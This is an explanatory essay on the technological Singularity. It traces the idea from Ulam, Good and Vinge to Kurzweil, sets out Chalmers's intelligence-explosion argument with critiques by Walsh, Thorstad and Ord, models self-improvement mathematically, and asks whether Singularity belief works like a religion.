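# The Singularity: technological milestone or belief system?

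## What the Singularity means, and what the dispute is about

The Singularity is a predicted point when machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence, after which change becomes too fast or too strange for people today to foresee. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In 2026, the heads of several technology companies announced that it had begun.

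People have long disagreed about what kind of idea the Singularity is. In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device* (2005), an interview with Kurzweil for *Asimov's Science Fiction*, Cory Doctorow began by admitting that he could not tell whether it was "a technical belief system or a spiritual one". Doctorow is a novelist who had used the idea in his own stories, so he was hardly hostile to it. Near the end, he suggested that the answer might be a mixture of both. Both of his options are belief systems, though, and many people who expect the Singularity would reject that term because they think they are making a forecast.

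### Where the word comes from

The term goes back to *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave the conversation one sentence in a long article and did not elaborate. The passage doesn't mention intelligent machines, and it comes just after a description of von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in science.

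Ulam was a mathematician too, and "essential singularity" is a term in complex analysis for a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it approaches no limit, finite or infinite. On the next page he described von Neumann's way of forecasting from his knowledge of history as "a sort of analytic continuation", which in complex analysis means extending a function beyond the region where it was first known. The two phrases suggest a point where extrapolation from the past stops working. Later writers mostly took the image from black holes.

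The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that far surpassed the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person would design still better machines, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

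Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, put von Neumann's word and Good's mechanism together. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium with NASA among its sponsors, defined the event by its cause, the creation through technology of entities with greater than human intelligence. Its effect would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noticed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, and he thought ordinary progress was not enough. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He saw four ways of getting there:

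- computers that "wake up";
- large networks that do so together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge had written of all the previous rules disappearing "perhaps in the blink of an eye", but Kurzweil, who argued from long curves of technological growth, told Doctorow that the Singularity would be "gradual, smooth". He expected researchers to scan the brain, model it region by region and use its methods in AI, while people merged with their machines. Microscopic robots would first kill pathogens, later cancer cells, and eventually enter the brain to extend memory. Kurzweil thought such small steps would add up to a great leap, with the old way of thinking overlapping the new as typewriters overlapped with word processors.

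### Three schools, and where they conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches smarter-than-human AI, complained that people were mashing these ideas into "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
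|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence and produce a future weirder than most science fiction | The future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart | Vinge |
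| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than any human would use their intelligence to make themselves smarter again | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Someone can accept all three core claims, and Yudkowsky thought they support each other, but the strong claims contradict each other. Suppose engineers build a smarter-than-human machine, and someone asks what technology will look like ten years later. A believer in smooth curves would use the curve to predict the answer. A believer in the strong event-horizon claim would say that nobody can predict it. A believer in the strong intelligence-explosion claim would expect technology to be far above the old curve, because the minds doing the research would now run at the speed of transistors.

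Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for a given price, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. This forecast contradicts both of the other schools. The intelligence explosion does not require a smooth exponential path.

This matters when testing "the Singularity" against the record. If computing keeps improving at its usual pace for years after machines overtake people, that would support Kurzweil's school and count against the strong intelligence-explosion claim. Showing that Kurzweil's curves are unreliable, however, does little to weaken Good's argument, which concerns what a capable machine would do and doesn't depend on any curve.

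Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word, which is wrong if one counts Ulam's sentence, though Vinge does seem to have been the one who linked it with superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky also listed a "dreaded fourth meaning", which he called Apocalyptism, that people pick up at third hand: a bunch of crazy nerds expects some huge unspecified nerd thing to happen, and "It's geek religion, man." It annoyed him that people arrive at this meaning without having taken in any of the three actual theses. It is useless as a definition of the event, but people who call the Singularity a geek religion are usually describing the people who expect it.

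### A common definition, and two different futures

The term "Singularity" has so many meanings that it may not refer to a single idea. Even LessWrong, an online forum where many people who take the intelligence explosion seriously discuss it, describes the Singularity in its reference pages as a term with a number of different meanings. Amnon Eden, who co-edited a 2013 volume in which critics answered each essay, nevertheless concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that all careful accounts of a Singularity by the middle of this century share three features.

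Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity. Writers disagree about which one, and Eden's examples include intelligence, computations per second per dollar and economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in history beyond which people cannot see. Eden preferred to draw this metaphor from black holes rather than from mathematics. Superintelligence is ability so far above the human level that ordinary measures, such as IQ, become meaningless.

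The founding sources fit this definition to different degrees. Von Neumann's conversation, as Ulam reported it, includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence. Kurzweil includes acceleration and superintelligence, but his smooth merger counts as a discontinuity only because Eden let the turning point last anywhere from a few hours to several decades. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discussed as a critic, accepted acceleration and superintelligence but rejected the discontinuity, arguing that on a cosmic scale there is no reason to rank this step above earlier steps towards complexity. Chaisson's view may therefore be closer to Kurzweil's than the label "critic" suggests.

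Eden also distinguished between scenarios in which machines become superintelligent and those in which people do. Vinge called the human route intelligence amplification. It could involve drugs, implants, or computers that work so closely with their users that the pair outthinks anyone alive. Eden blamed much of the public confusion on the use of one word for both scenarios, since writers usually present the machine scenario as a threat to human existence and the enhanced-human scenario as an escape from disease and ageing. He associated Kurzweil with the enhanced-human scenario.

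The association of machines with dread and of human enhancement with hope is only rough. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building intelligent machines, but by the end of his paper he had lost confidence in that. An early reader had pointed out that amplification would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge thought that a mind built from nothing might be gentler than one that evolved through millions of years of violent competition.

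The proponents, meaning people who treat an intelligence explosion as a serious near-term possibility, include many who do not welcome it. Vinge listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible outcomes and was not sure that it was the most frightening one. He said he would feel more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, considers it evident that the world is in the early stages of the singularity. His October 2026 lecture to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, published as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), concentrated instead on how humanity could share the benefits given "proper foresight and restraint", though he promised to write more about the risks.

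### Neighbouring terms

Discussions of the Singularity also use other terms with different meanings. Human-level AI, which the industry usually calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the level of ability at which a system can do roughly the range of intellectual work that people do. At the level of superintelligence, a machine far surpasses the best humans at nearly all of that work. Vinge distinguished between kinds of superintelligence. He considered a human-like mind running a million times faster to be superhuman in a weak sense. He asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" and doubted that speed alone was the interesting case.

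Recursive self-improvement is a process, in which each improvement to an AI system raises its capacity to make the next. It can begin before a machine reaches human level at everything, and it can also peter out, if each round of improvement yields less than the one before. An intelligence explosion requires the process to speed up. Researchers who study it now often avoid the word "Singularity" and specify the feedback loop. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, for instance, separates the cases by what AI has to improve for progress to accelerate:

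- in a software explosion, better software is enough by itself;
- in an AI-technology explosion, AI also has to improve chip designs and other chip technology;
- in a full-stack explosion, AI has to improve chip production as well, which is slower because it means building new factories.

Public statements in 2026 were much looser. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam, 2026) compared remarks by four executives and found that they used the same terms for different positions. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". In July, Elon Musk and then Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the singularity was already here. A year earlier, Altman had written only of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he said was not the same as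 a system rewriting its own code with full autonomy. Huang later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026). This does not contradict his claim about AGI, which is a different threshold from the Singularity.

Press definitions also differ. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. TechSpot (2026) describes it as a time when AI becomes smarter than humans and no one can predict or control the resulting changes. The first definition could be met today without the second, since a system can speed up research on its successor while remaining worse than people at many tasks.

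Stripe, a payments company, may use the term most loosely. Its leaders told shareholders in August 2026 that the singularity had started on 1 January. They cited "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a jump in the number of new firms, in a passage that *The silicon god delusion* quotes with some scorn. They distanced themselves from "millenarian forecasts", meaning prophecies of a coming perfected age. Their singularity involves acceleration and a turning point but does not require a superhuman mind, so it is close to what von Neumann described in conversation and falls outside Vinge's definition.

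Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, objected that none of the executives had defined what they were announcing. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that progress along them is uneven, so he doubts later generations will be able to point to a single moment. The Week also reported a different difficulty raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that people might pass the Singularity without noticing, just as someone falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon without noticing.

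### Two claims about two subjects

The milestone claim is that the Singularity is a technical event, and that people should judge predictions of it as they judge any other engineering forecast, by asking what would cause it, what might prevent it and how anybody could tell. Vinge partly answered the last question by describing the symptoms he would expect if the Singularity were not coming. Hardware performance would level off because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep it rising, and the world would have very powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up". Shivam similarly calls recursive self-improvement a threshold that one can in principle check. Critics as well as proponents can hold the milestone claim, because it does not say that the event will happen. Marcus, for example, is also making an engineering forecast when he writes that no such moment will come this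 decade.

The belief-system claim has two parts. The first is that expecting the Singularity does for people what a religion or an ideology does, and the second is that they come to expect it for similar reasons. Doctorow's interview contains an early sketch of the first part. He described a system of belief with instructions for followers on caring for their bodies so that they live long enough to transcend them, concern about unbelievers who obstruct its goals, and an answer to the question of what it is to be human. Critics mockingly call this "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. Eden objected that such talk delegitimises the debate, but acknowledged that many critics regard the Singularity as a religious idea.

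The milestone claim is about an event, and the belief-system claim is about the people who expect it. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, quote Altman making remarks relevant to both: "We are now, like, in the singularity", and then, "I've been waiting for this my whole life". Whether the first remark is true depends on what machines can do, not on what Altman wants, so measurements of AI systems can help test it. They cannot show why Altman or anyone else was waiting. A history of what people in his circle hoped for and feared could help explain that, but it would not show how fast software is improving.

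Both claims could therefore be true. Machines might set off an intelligence explosion in front of people who had awaited it as a deliverance and believed in it long before they had good evidence. It is also possible that only one claim is true, or that neither is, if the expectation turns out to be sober and carefully argued but mistaken. A separate question is whether learning that people hold a belief for religious reasons should make anyone else less confident of it. That depends on the other evidence for the belief.

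## The argument that machines will design better machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few sentences. Starting from an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that outdoes people at all intellectual work, he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any person could.
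3. It could build a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same again.
4. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

There is a gap before the third step, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closed it by pointing out that the first ultraintelligent machine is one that people can design, so a better designer than people should be able to design a better machine. This gets the process started but doesn't show how big the later improvements will be or how long each will take, and most of the serious disagreement is about those two things.

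### Chalmers's version

Chalmers wanted to lay the argument out so that opponents could see exactly what they would have to deny. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises come to this:

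1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Together the premises imply that there will be superintelligence (AI++). Chalmers chose loose time limits to keep the prediction conservative. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He put the chance of AI before 2100 at over one half, though he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. The philosopher Jesse Prinz took the time limits to mean that nobody alive today will see AI++, barring some dramatic extension of human life, but "within centuries" sets only a latest date.

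Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, a ban on research or lack of interest. Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk. In an essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Pigliucci complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and hedged every line against "anything that may get in the way".

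The published paper defines the terms, at least in outline. It also addresses most of the complaint about hedging, because Chalmers saw that his conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that might prevent a singularity counted as a defeater. Diminishing returns to research, for example, do not count as a defeater but would make the argument wrong if they set in early enough. Chalmers admitted that resource shortages could be classified either way.

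### Reaching human level

Chalmers gave two arguments for expecting AI at all. The first is that if the brain is a machine whose parts follow physical laws, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster.

Philosophers had disputed the possibility of human-level AI for decades. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond anything a computer program can do, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain does not work by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replied that an AI need not be a conventional computer. Penrose and Dreyfus both allowed that the brain might be some other kind of mechanism, which engineers might be able to build. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect imitation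 of a brain might still have no mind. Chalmers set this aside by judging intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

He acknowledged that AI researchers had started out optimistic about one method after another and ended up disappointed, and he quoted the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "A year spent in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God".

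Two careful critics don't contest the premise that machines could reach roughly human intelligence. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), expected machines to pass the human level within thirty or forty years and said many of his colleagues agreed. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), granted for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence and that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea. Both deny that an explosive growth in intelligence would follow. The logician Selmer Bringsjord, by contrast, attacks the premises themselves as articles of faith.

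### Improving on it

Chalmers expected AI+ soon after AI because engineers would probably reach AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar problem, since past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Programs and learning algorithms look more promising, because people nearly always find ways to improve them.

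Walsh rejected this for machine learning, accusing Chalmers of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. He considered this distinction one of the strongest arguments against the Singularity. Learning algorithms often reach a limit on a particular task that no amount of tuning can overcome. By 2016, deep learning had made speech recognition far better, mostly through larger networks and more data. Better speech recognition had not improved deep learning in turn, and people had made every improvement to the algorithms.

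That last observation is now out of date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026), a researcher at Oxford, lists cases in which AI has found better methods for training neural networks, discovered a faster way to multiply matrices, and helped to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Ord calls these minor examples of partial automation, and Walsh's distinction still holds, because a system can contribute to research on its successor without being able to take over that research.

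Walsh also asked why improvement should take off at the human level. If proponents answer that only people are clever enough to design new intelligence, they assume that people are clever enough to start an explosion, which is what they set out to show. Chalmers had partly anticipated this by allowing that a system well below human level might be able to improve itself, in which case the process could start earlier. Walsh allowed that some other level might be a tipping point. So neither position depends on the human level being special, and the question is whether people can build a system above the tipping point.

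Language models cannot produce a series of better models solely by having each one write the training data for the next. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) show why in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. When a successor learns only to match the text of an existing model, its training error has two parts. The first is the unpredictability of the old model's text, which the successor cannot change. The second is the mismatch between the two models, which falls to zero when the successor is an exact copy, so a copy is the best possible result.

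In practice the result can be worse than a copy. In a simplified version of the process, each generation learns from a sample of $N$ outputs from the previous one and loses, on average, a fraction $1/N$ of the remaining variety. Outputs missing from the sample, most often rare ones, never come back.

Zenil and colleagues argue that self-improvement needs a check that the model does not control, but they don't conclude that it is impossible. A chess program can generate all its own training games because the rules still determine who won. A proof checker can provide such a check for mathematics, and a stopwatch can for code that is supposed to run faster. Broad self-improvement is harder because the system would also have to improve its own tests, and it might then start to accept wrong answers because they agree with its own judgments.

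Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* after reviewing experiments. With Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers, progress stopped after a few rounds. Experiments published in 2024 found that models without outside feedback often made their reasoning worse by revising it. The models tested are now two or three years old, so these results are weak evidence about where today's systems level off. The review also draws a more durable distinction between weak self-improvement, where a system gets better within a fixed method, and strong self-improvement, where it gets better at improving. Zhang and colleagues think no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind.

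Zhang and colleagues connect this argument with von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines, which he began in the late 1940s. He thought there was a critical size below which each machine could only make something simpler than itself, and above which the process "can become explosive". He never defined the threshold precisely. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize, by analogy, that for language models it is the point where a system can obtain and modify an adequate description of its own workings.

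Neither paper refutes Good's argument, because he imagined a machine that designs other machines, and designers can test what they build. However, testing takes time, and this matters a good deal.

### Keeping the improvements going

Getting from AI+ to superintelligence requires the improvements to continue over many generations. Chalmers argued that if each system is significantly more intelligent than its creator, and can create a system significantly more intelligent than itself, then enough repetitions will lead to superintelligence. This depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

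He admitted that the thesis could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might allow only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, these gains would compound to only about 21%, far short of an explosion. Walsh likewise argued that a system could improve itself infinitely many times without ever doubling its intelligence. He thought most AI systems had shown diminishing returns, with easy progress at the start and great difficulty afterwards.

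Chalmers thought the opposite was at least as likely. He argued that small differences in ability can have large effects, citing Alan Turing, whose designs led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objected that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Critics can accept that returns were high then without accepting that they will stay high. Thorstad also noted that Chalmers had moved from intelligence to design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support, though they don't show that it is false.

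Thorstad's case against it begins with the burden of proof. He regards many generations of very fast growth as an extraordinary claim, so its defenders need extraordinary evidence. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 had it reaching infinity by 2026. The United Nations instead projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. (The forecaster Theodore Modis has made a similar complaint about people who mistake the early part of an S-curve for an exponential.)

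Thorstad then gives four reasons to expect AI to slow down as well.

Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held over that period only because the industry kept adding researchers and money. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the problems themselves are what make progress difficult.

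The slowest part of a process also limits how much the whole can speed up. If one hour of a ten-hour job cannot be shortened, making the other nine instantaneous speeds up the job only tenfold. Better AI may need new mines, power stations and chip factories, and even if machines can help build all of these faster, it is hard to believe that they could suddenly build them thousands of times faster.

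Chips also face physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them into a chip creates heat that engineers struggle to remove.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad doubts that anyone can give that statement a useful meaning. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

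The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because Elo, the usual measure of players' strength, is a logarithmic scale, as Ord points out. Each year, a program whose rating rises by a constant amount multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by a constant factor, so one can describe the same progress as linear or exponential. Walsh had raised this as a quibble about the Singularity in general, and Chalmers conceded that almost any measure on which his argument works has a rescaled version on which it fails. Critics who cite linear progress need to defend their choice of scale as much as proponents who cite exponential progress do.

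Walsh's other objections mostly concern how far the process could go. He argued that speed is not intelligence. Adapting Vinge's remark about a fast-thinking dog, he noted that the dog still wouldn't play chess. This objection applies to people who expect faster chips alone to produce superintelligence, but not to Chalmers, who had explicitly refused to count speed as intelligence. Walsh also pointed to problems that no amount of computing can solve and to others whose difficulty grows faster than any exponential improvement. Humans face the same problems, so these don't show that the limit on machine intelligence is near the human level. Walsh saw little reason to assume the limit was far above that level either, while Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the upper limit.

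Marcus and others maintain that there is no single thing called intelligence. Chalmers held that the argument would still work with any ability, such as programming, that helps a system build successors with more of that ability, provided that increasing it also increases some other ability people care about. He said it was an open question whether better programming would bring better scientific or political judgement.

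### The claim as an equation

Much of this dispute can come down to one number. Let $A$ stand for the capability of AI systems. Recent models of self-improvement often start from an equation that Ord sets out in slightly different letters:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^k$$

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises. The constant $c$ sets the initial speed, and the exponent $k$ determines how the speed changes as $A$ grows. Doubling the capability of AI doubles the speed of progress if $k$ is 1, less than doubles it if $k$ is below 1, and more than doubles it if $k$ is above 1.

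Suppose $A$ starts at 1 and $c$ is 0.5 a year. After $t$ years, $A$ is $(1 + t/4)^2$ for $k = 0.5$, $e^{t/2}$ for $k = 1$, and $1/(1 - t/4)^2$ for $k = 1.5$.

| Years | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

The case $k = 1$ is ordinary exponential growth. With $k = 1.5$, the curve becomes vertical at exactly four years, a point mathematicians call a singularity. After one year, though, the highest figure is only about 14% above the lowest. Telling these futures apart at that point would require a far more precise measure of AI capability than anyone has.

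Diminishing returns do not automatically push $k$ below 1. Ord shows this with a standard economic model of research in which two effects slow progress down. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work, and ideas get harder to find as the field advances. But suppose that AI does the research and that $A$ measures how efficiently it uses its computers. Each gain in efficiency then also enlarges the research workforce, since the same computers can run more AI researchers. With the amount of computing fixed, the exponent comes out as

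$$k = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

where $\lambda$ (at most 1) measures how much extra researchers help and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, for instance, $k$ is 1.25 if $\beta$ is 0.5 and only 0.75 if $\beta$ is 1. Thorstad's evidence shows that $\beta$ is greater than zero in many fields. To rule out explosive growth in this model, he would need to show that it is at least as large as $\lambda$, and researchers have only begun to estimate either number for the real feedback loop. Ord adds that the model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour and leaves out any growth in intelligence itself.

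The equation also clarifies Thorstad's disagreement with Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* presented a model of the explosion. In that model, the rate of progress equals the design effort applied to AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom assumed that effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence and that difficulty falls in the same proportion, which amounts to setting $k$ at 2. He justified the falling difficulty with Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort had doubled AI's capability every eighteen months. But the chip-research figures show that effort had not been constant, and Thorstad doubts that intelligence had doubled along with the hardware. If difficulty rises instead, Bostrom's model gives less than exponential growth.

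The formula favours proponents because no positive value of $k$ can represent gains that halve each time, which would keep capability below a fixed limit. Even with $k$ at 0.5, capability eventually passes any given level. If research runs into a real ceiling, as Walsh thought it might, the model needs an extra term to stop growth.

### How long each cycle takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, but AI development goes in rounds. Researchers train a system, test it, and use it to help build the next one. In his August 2026 paper, Ord replaced the smooth curve with separate cycles and tracked how long each one lasts. He found that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the total gains from the cycles grow without limit while their durations add up to a finite time. The time per cycle therefore has to shrink quickly towards zero.

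Compare cycles fixed at six months with cycles that start at six months and halve each time.

| Cycles completed | Time elapsed, fixed cycles | Time elapsed, halving cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 10.5 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 11.25 months |
| 10 | 5 years | 11.99 months |
| 20 | 10 years | 30 seconds short of 12 months |

If every cycle takes six months, a system that doubles its capability each cycle is 4 times as capable after one year and 256 times as capable after four. Even if it squared its capability each cycle, or grew faster than that, its capability would still be finite on any given date, because only finitely many cycles would have taken place.

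If each cycle takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into the first year. Even a system that starts at 1 and adds 1 each cycle would reach infinity by the end of the year, although with 30 seconds to go it would have reached only 21. If the cycles shrink too slowly, there is no singularity. Cycles of six months, three, two, one and a half and so on (six months divided by the cycle's number) also approach zero, but their total length has no limit.

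This contradicts the usual reading of the equation, in which any $k$ above 1 leads to infinity. When cycles take time, growth is normally faster than exponential but never becomes vertical. Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year without reaching a singularity.

The idea of shrinking cycles goes back to a 1985 paper by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. He imagined AIs taking over the research behind Moore's law. The first doubling of computer speed would take two years, but the AIs would then run twice as fast, so the next would take one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continued, computer speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year.

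Ord thinks real cycles are highly unlikely to shrink like this. Developing a new technology for printing chips takes decades, and improving how companies train their large models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model within seconds, but the benefit soon runs out unless the model itself changes. The independent checks that Zenil and colleagues call for also take time, particularly when they involve physical experiments. Ord's best guess is that progress would speed up as machines replaced people, settle into much faster exponential growth once the cycles could get no shorter, and finally level off.

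So Ord's result counts against a literal infinity, but he isn't sure that anyone in the field expects one. Kurzweil didn't expect one. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he doubted that one could get "infinite information processing, from a finite world", and he preferred an equation whose curve never becomes vertical.

Chalmers's argument requires far less. If superintelligence takes a hundredfold increase in some ability, and each generation improves on the last by 10%, then 49 generations are enough. At a fixed six months each, that takes about 25 years, which meets his standard of "within decades" even if the cycle never shortens. At one month each, it takes about four years. Thorstad disputes a stronger claim, that machines would *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he says that even a doubling every two years would be too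 slow for that. Even if Thorstad is right about the speed, Chalmers could still be right about the outcome, provided that the 10% gains continue. Ord also warns that AI could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. If it only made research ten times faster, society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

### What makes it an engineering claim

In this form, the intelligence explosion is an engineering claim. Its mechanism is AI doing the research that improves AI, and the quantities to measure are the return on each round of research and the time each round takes. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their cycle times. There will be no explosion, however clever the first machines are, if gains shrink from one generation to the next, as they do in Chalmers's halving series, or if some stage of the work cannot be sped up.

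Measurements over a few years can neither confirm nor exclude that growth will run to infinity, because that depends on the whole future curve. Thorstad used the same reasoning against Chalmers's Turing example, and it also applies to critics who point to a few years of slowing progress.

The choice of measure also matters. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely used "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. Ord notes that the time horizon could rise to infinity just because a system had stopped making mistakes on a fairly narrow range of computer work. The system might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with anything original.

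Many popular versions of the Singularity cannot fail in these ways because they leave out the parts that could. Chalmers distinguished his own use of the word from a loose sense in which ever-faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. The loose sense gives no mechanism, and almost any eventful decade would fit it. Altman and Musk named nothing that had crossed a threshold. Stripe's jump in new firms can at least be counted, but it could happen without machines improving machines. The strong event-horizon claim does give a cause, superhuman intelligence, but if nothing about the aftermath is predictable, no later event could count against the claim. Kurzweil's smooth curves could turn out to be wrong, but his forecast depends on the trend continuing, which it could do for years without any machine designing a better one.

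## What critics compare with religion

Critics who liken the Singularity to a religion usually mean the hopes people attach to it, such as an end to death, new bodies and a universe that wakes up, not just the idea of machines that design better machines. Some are scholars of religion who compared the texts closely, and others were mostly joking. Whether the comparison is meaningful depends partly on the definition of "religion", which scholars have never agreed on.

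### What counts as a religion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* describes definitions of religion based on what people believe in. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed "belief in spiritual beings" as the minimum. Later scholars added impersonal powers such as karma and the Dao, which brought in forms of Buddhism that Tylor's definition had excluded. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack's definition requires something "superempirical", meaning something that is neither empirical nor the product of anything empirical. A superintelligent machine would not qualify, because people could observe it and engineers would have built it.

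Religion can also be defined by what it does for people. The sociologist Émile Durkheim defined it as any system of practices that unites people into a single moral community, and the theologian Paul Tillich as whatever dominant concern organizes a person's values. By these definitions, the Singularity is easily a religion for anyone who has arranged their life around it, but so are nationalism, Marxism and, on some accounts, devoted celebrity fandom. Because definitions this broad apply nearly everywhere, it is not very informative that they also apply to technologists.

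Other scholars list features typical of religions and require enough of them, without making any one essential. The philosopher William Alston listed nine and did not say how many were enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with five:

- belief in superempirical beings or powers;
- ethical norms;
- worship rituals;
- benefits that people expect from taking part;
- a sense among the participants that they are a distinct community.

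In this illustration, three features make a borderline religion and two make at most a "quasi-religion". Someone who finds Kurzweil's graphs convincing may have none of them. An activist has three of them if they join a group to bring about the Singularity, live by its principles and expect to gain centuries of life by doing so. If the list-maker then requires belief in something superempirical, the activist no longer qualifies.

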